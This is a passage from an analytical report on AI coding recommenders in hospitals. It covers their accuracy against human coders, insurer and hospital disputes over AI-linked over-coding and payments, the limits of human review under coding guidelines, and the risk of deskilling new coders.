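Another option is to divide the records by type. Lu and colleagues compared an earlier version of HAN with a coder's decisions on 2,632 stays from February to April 2023. HAN got every code right in only 17% of the stays. In 28% it missed the principal diagnosis, in 50% it got the principal diagnosis right but at least one secondary diagnosis wrong, and in the remaining 5% it got nothing right.

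The program's reliability varied greatly between groups of diseases. The team measured agreement on the broad disease category with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.87 for infectious diseases and 0.85 for respiratory diseases, but 0.51 for endocrine diseases, 0.42 for pregnancy and childbirth, and 0.30 for eye diseases. The program put 310 stays under circulatory diseases, compared with the coder's 184, and 237 under endocrine diseases, compared with the coder's 132. It may have been picking long-standing conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes as the reason for admission.

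On these figures, a hospital could give junior coders the infectious and respiratory stays, about 31% of the total, and keep the eye, maternity and endocrine stays for seniors. It would have to sort them by ward, because the category the AI assigns is least reliable for the stays that most need a senior. Lu and colleagues also found that the relative weights that determine payment did not differ significantly between AI and coder in 23 departments, including cardiology, nephrology and urology, but did in 12, including endocrinology. A non-significant difference is weak evidence of agreement, though, because a department may have had few records, and payments that are too high can cancel out others that are too low.

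High agreement on the broad category is also weak evidence of accuracy on secondary diagnoses, which were the most common source of error. One senior coder supplied the human answers, so low agreement in some groups may partly reflect that person's habits. A hospital would need to repeat the comparison with its own coders, and again after each new model. In the 2024 study by Dai and colleagues, a version of PubMedGPT-2 raised the average kappa on the same stays from 0.59 to 0.71.

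Hospitals have another reason to involve senior coders when they use a model from elsewhere. BioMistral's F1 score fell from 0.78 in Kaohsiung to 0.64 at a hospital in Taitung, where doctors write their notes differently. A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere can expect its coders to make more corrections than the seller's test results suggest.

### Over-coding and payment

The scores in the coder experiments count an extra code and a missing code as equal errors, but payers treat them differently because an unjustified secondary diagnosis can move a stay into a better-paid group. Recommenders that read more of the record find more secondary diagnoses. In Kaohsiung, adding the medical history improved BioMistral more than adding any other section. But a history lists old conditions along with current ones, and Dai and colleagues warn that relying on it naively could lead to over-coding.

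The main evidence on payments comes from American insurers, who have an interest in the outcome. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) covers claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans from April 2022 to March 2025 for stays that a hospital can code at different levels of severity. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of these stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

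Part of that contrast comes from how the team sorted the hospitals. Selecting the tenth with the largest increase guarantees a large increase in that group, and it favours hospitals that happened to start low. This is regression to the mean again, this time among hospitals rather than coders.

The increase in coding for maternity stays is harder to justify. In hospitals where coding of anaemia after acute bleeding grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity stays with that code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the test by Chen, Hsu and Chen, deleting this code changed the payment group for 8.6% of stays. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays with the code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. The insurer audited a set of these cases with its own obstetrician, and fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for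 the diagnosis.

The audit is good evidence that many of those codes were unjustified, although it covers one extreme case and the insurer chose the auditor. The evidence that AI caused them is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing and press releases about hospitals buying AI tools, without comparing hospitals that used AI coding with those that did not. They also cite a federal finding that hospitals were billing Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, for increasingly severe cases from 2014 to 2019, when people still did the coding.

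Insurers' estimates have grown since. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) estimated that $663 million in national inpatient costs and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient costs "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a further analysis that BCBSA published in September 2026. In that analysis, the share of inpatient cases billed as medically complex rose from 37% at the start of 2023 to 40% at the end of 2025, at an estimated extra cost of $942 million over two years. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that.

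The American Hospital Association (AHA) disputes this in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), arguing that patients have become sicker, that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics and that coding rules have changed. It adds that insurers have themselves been accused of exaggerating diagnoses, at a cost to Medicare of $40 billion by one official estimate. Sicker patients would explain a general rise in complexity, but not why anaemia codes tripled in some hospitals while the number of transfusions barely changed.

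RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* makes a better objection, that the insurers misunderstand when a hospital may report an additional diagnosis. American rules allow a code for a condition that staff evaluated or monitored, so a hospital can properly code anaemia in a woman who had no transfusion. A speaker in a report by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, says that many tools find conditions that were already in the record but that hospitals had under-reported. Hospitals that initially coded anaemia in only 4.0% of maternity stays, compared with 7.9% at the others, may well have been missing cases.

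Razia Hashmi, vice president of clinical affairs at the insurers' association BCBSA, conceded that "there may be an element of correct coding there" but considered technology-enabled upcoding more likely, according to Muoio (2026) in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. The makers of the tools blame the billing system, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. An audit comparing records coded with and without AI, using doctors whom neither side employs, would be needed to separate better coding from over-coding.

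### What human review has to cover

The AHA says that human validation "remains essential" and that hospitals have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code correctly. Its fact sheet does not specify who should validate, how much of the record they should read or how experienced they should be.

Under the official American coding guidelines, coders may not code an abnormal laboratory result unless the doctor has indicated that it matters. If it seems to matter, they should ask the doctor. When a recommender highlights a low haemoglobin value and suggests the anaemia code, the value is real evidence for the code, but the coder is not yet allowed to enter it. Novices are likely to find such a suggestion especially hard to resist, because the highlighted value looks like proof.

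Under the guidelines, coders should also rely on the doctor's statement that a condition exists. If the note reads "acute blood loss anaemia", the coder should normally code it, even if the patient does not meet an auditor's criteria. Some of the cases in the insurer's audit may have been coded correctly under this rule even though the diagnosis was not medically justified. An expert coder cannot fix that alone, so a hospital needs a doctor to make the final check on diagnoses that raise the payment.

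AI now also drafts some of the notes. In a survey of 43 non-profit American hospitals in late 2024, 60% were testing or using software that listens to consultations and drafts the record, and 45% were testing or using autonomous coding. If one program drafts the note and another suggests a code based on it, a coder who checks the code against the note is comparing one AI's output with another's.

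Coders may also feel pressure to leave doubtful codes in place. Lu and colleagues list getting the best payment group among the everyday pressures on Taiwanese coders, along with deadlines and arguments with doctors over clinical notes. A reviewer with a revenue target has more reason to search for missing codes than to delete doubtful ones. Separate counts of the codes reviewers added and removed would show whether this is happening.

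### Losing the skill, or learning it faster

If experts are the best check on AI, hospitals need new coders to become experts, and they do that by coding. At December's rate of uptake, a Kaohsiung coder with 80 summaries a week would code only seven or eight by hand. This probably does little harm to someone who has already coded by hand for ten years, but a first-year coder might never get enough practice at searching a record from the beginning, which is necessary for catching a missing diagnosis.

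No experiment has tested whether AI suggestions weaken coders' own skills. Such an experiment would need to follow new coders with and without a recommender for months, and test all of them unaided at the start and the end. The Kaohsiung trial was long enough for early skill loss to appear, but its coders were certified and averaged 12 years' experience, and it did not test them unaided before and after.

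On the other hand, suggestions with evidence may help train new coders. Showing a suggested code beside the sentence that supports it, as with the gonococcal abscess, gives novices a worked example while they are thinking about that patient. For this reason, Chen and colleagues built their Taiwanese recommender partly as a training system. The best evidence comes from the customer support study, where agents who had followed the suggestions closely kept working faster when the software failed.

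However, coders get much less feedback than support agents, and without it a novice learns from the AI's wrong suggestions as readily as from its right ones. The AI can supply some of this feedback if the coder chooses a code before seeing its suggestion. In the 2024 study by Dai and colleagues, the AI helped reveal errors by professional coders in 50 of 2,632 cases, or 1.9%. The rate would surely be higher for beginners, who would learn from each case.

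A hospital could therefore have new coders do one record in five by hand and show them the AI's suggestions only afterwards. This would lose about a fifth of the time saving. Senior coders who review the disagreements could send them back with a sentence on whether the coder or the AI was right and why, which would both check the AI and train the new coder. The hospital could also use each new coder's monthly unaided scores on those records to judge when that person is ready to review the AI alone.
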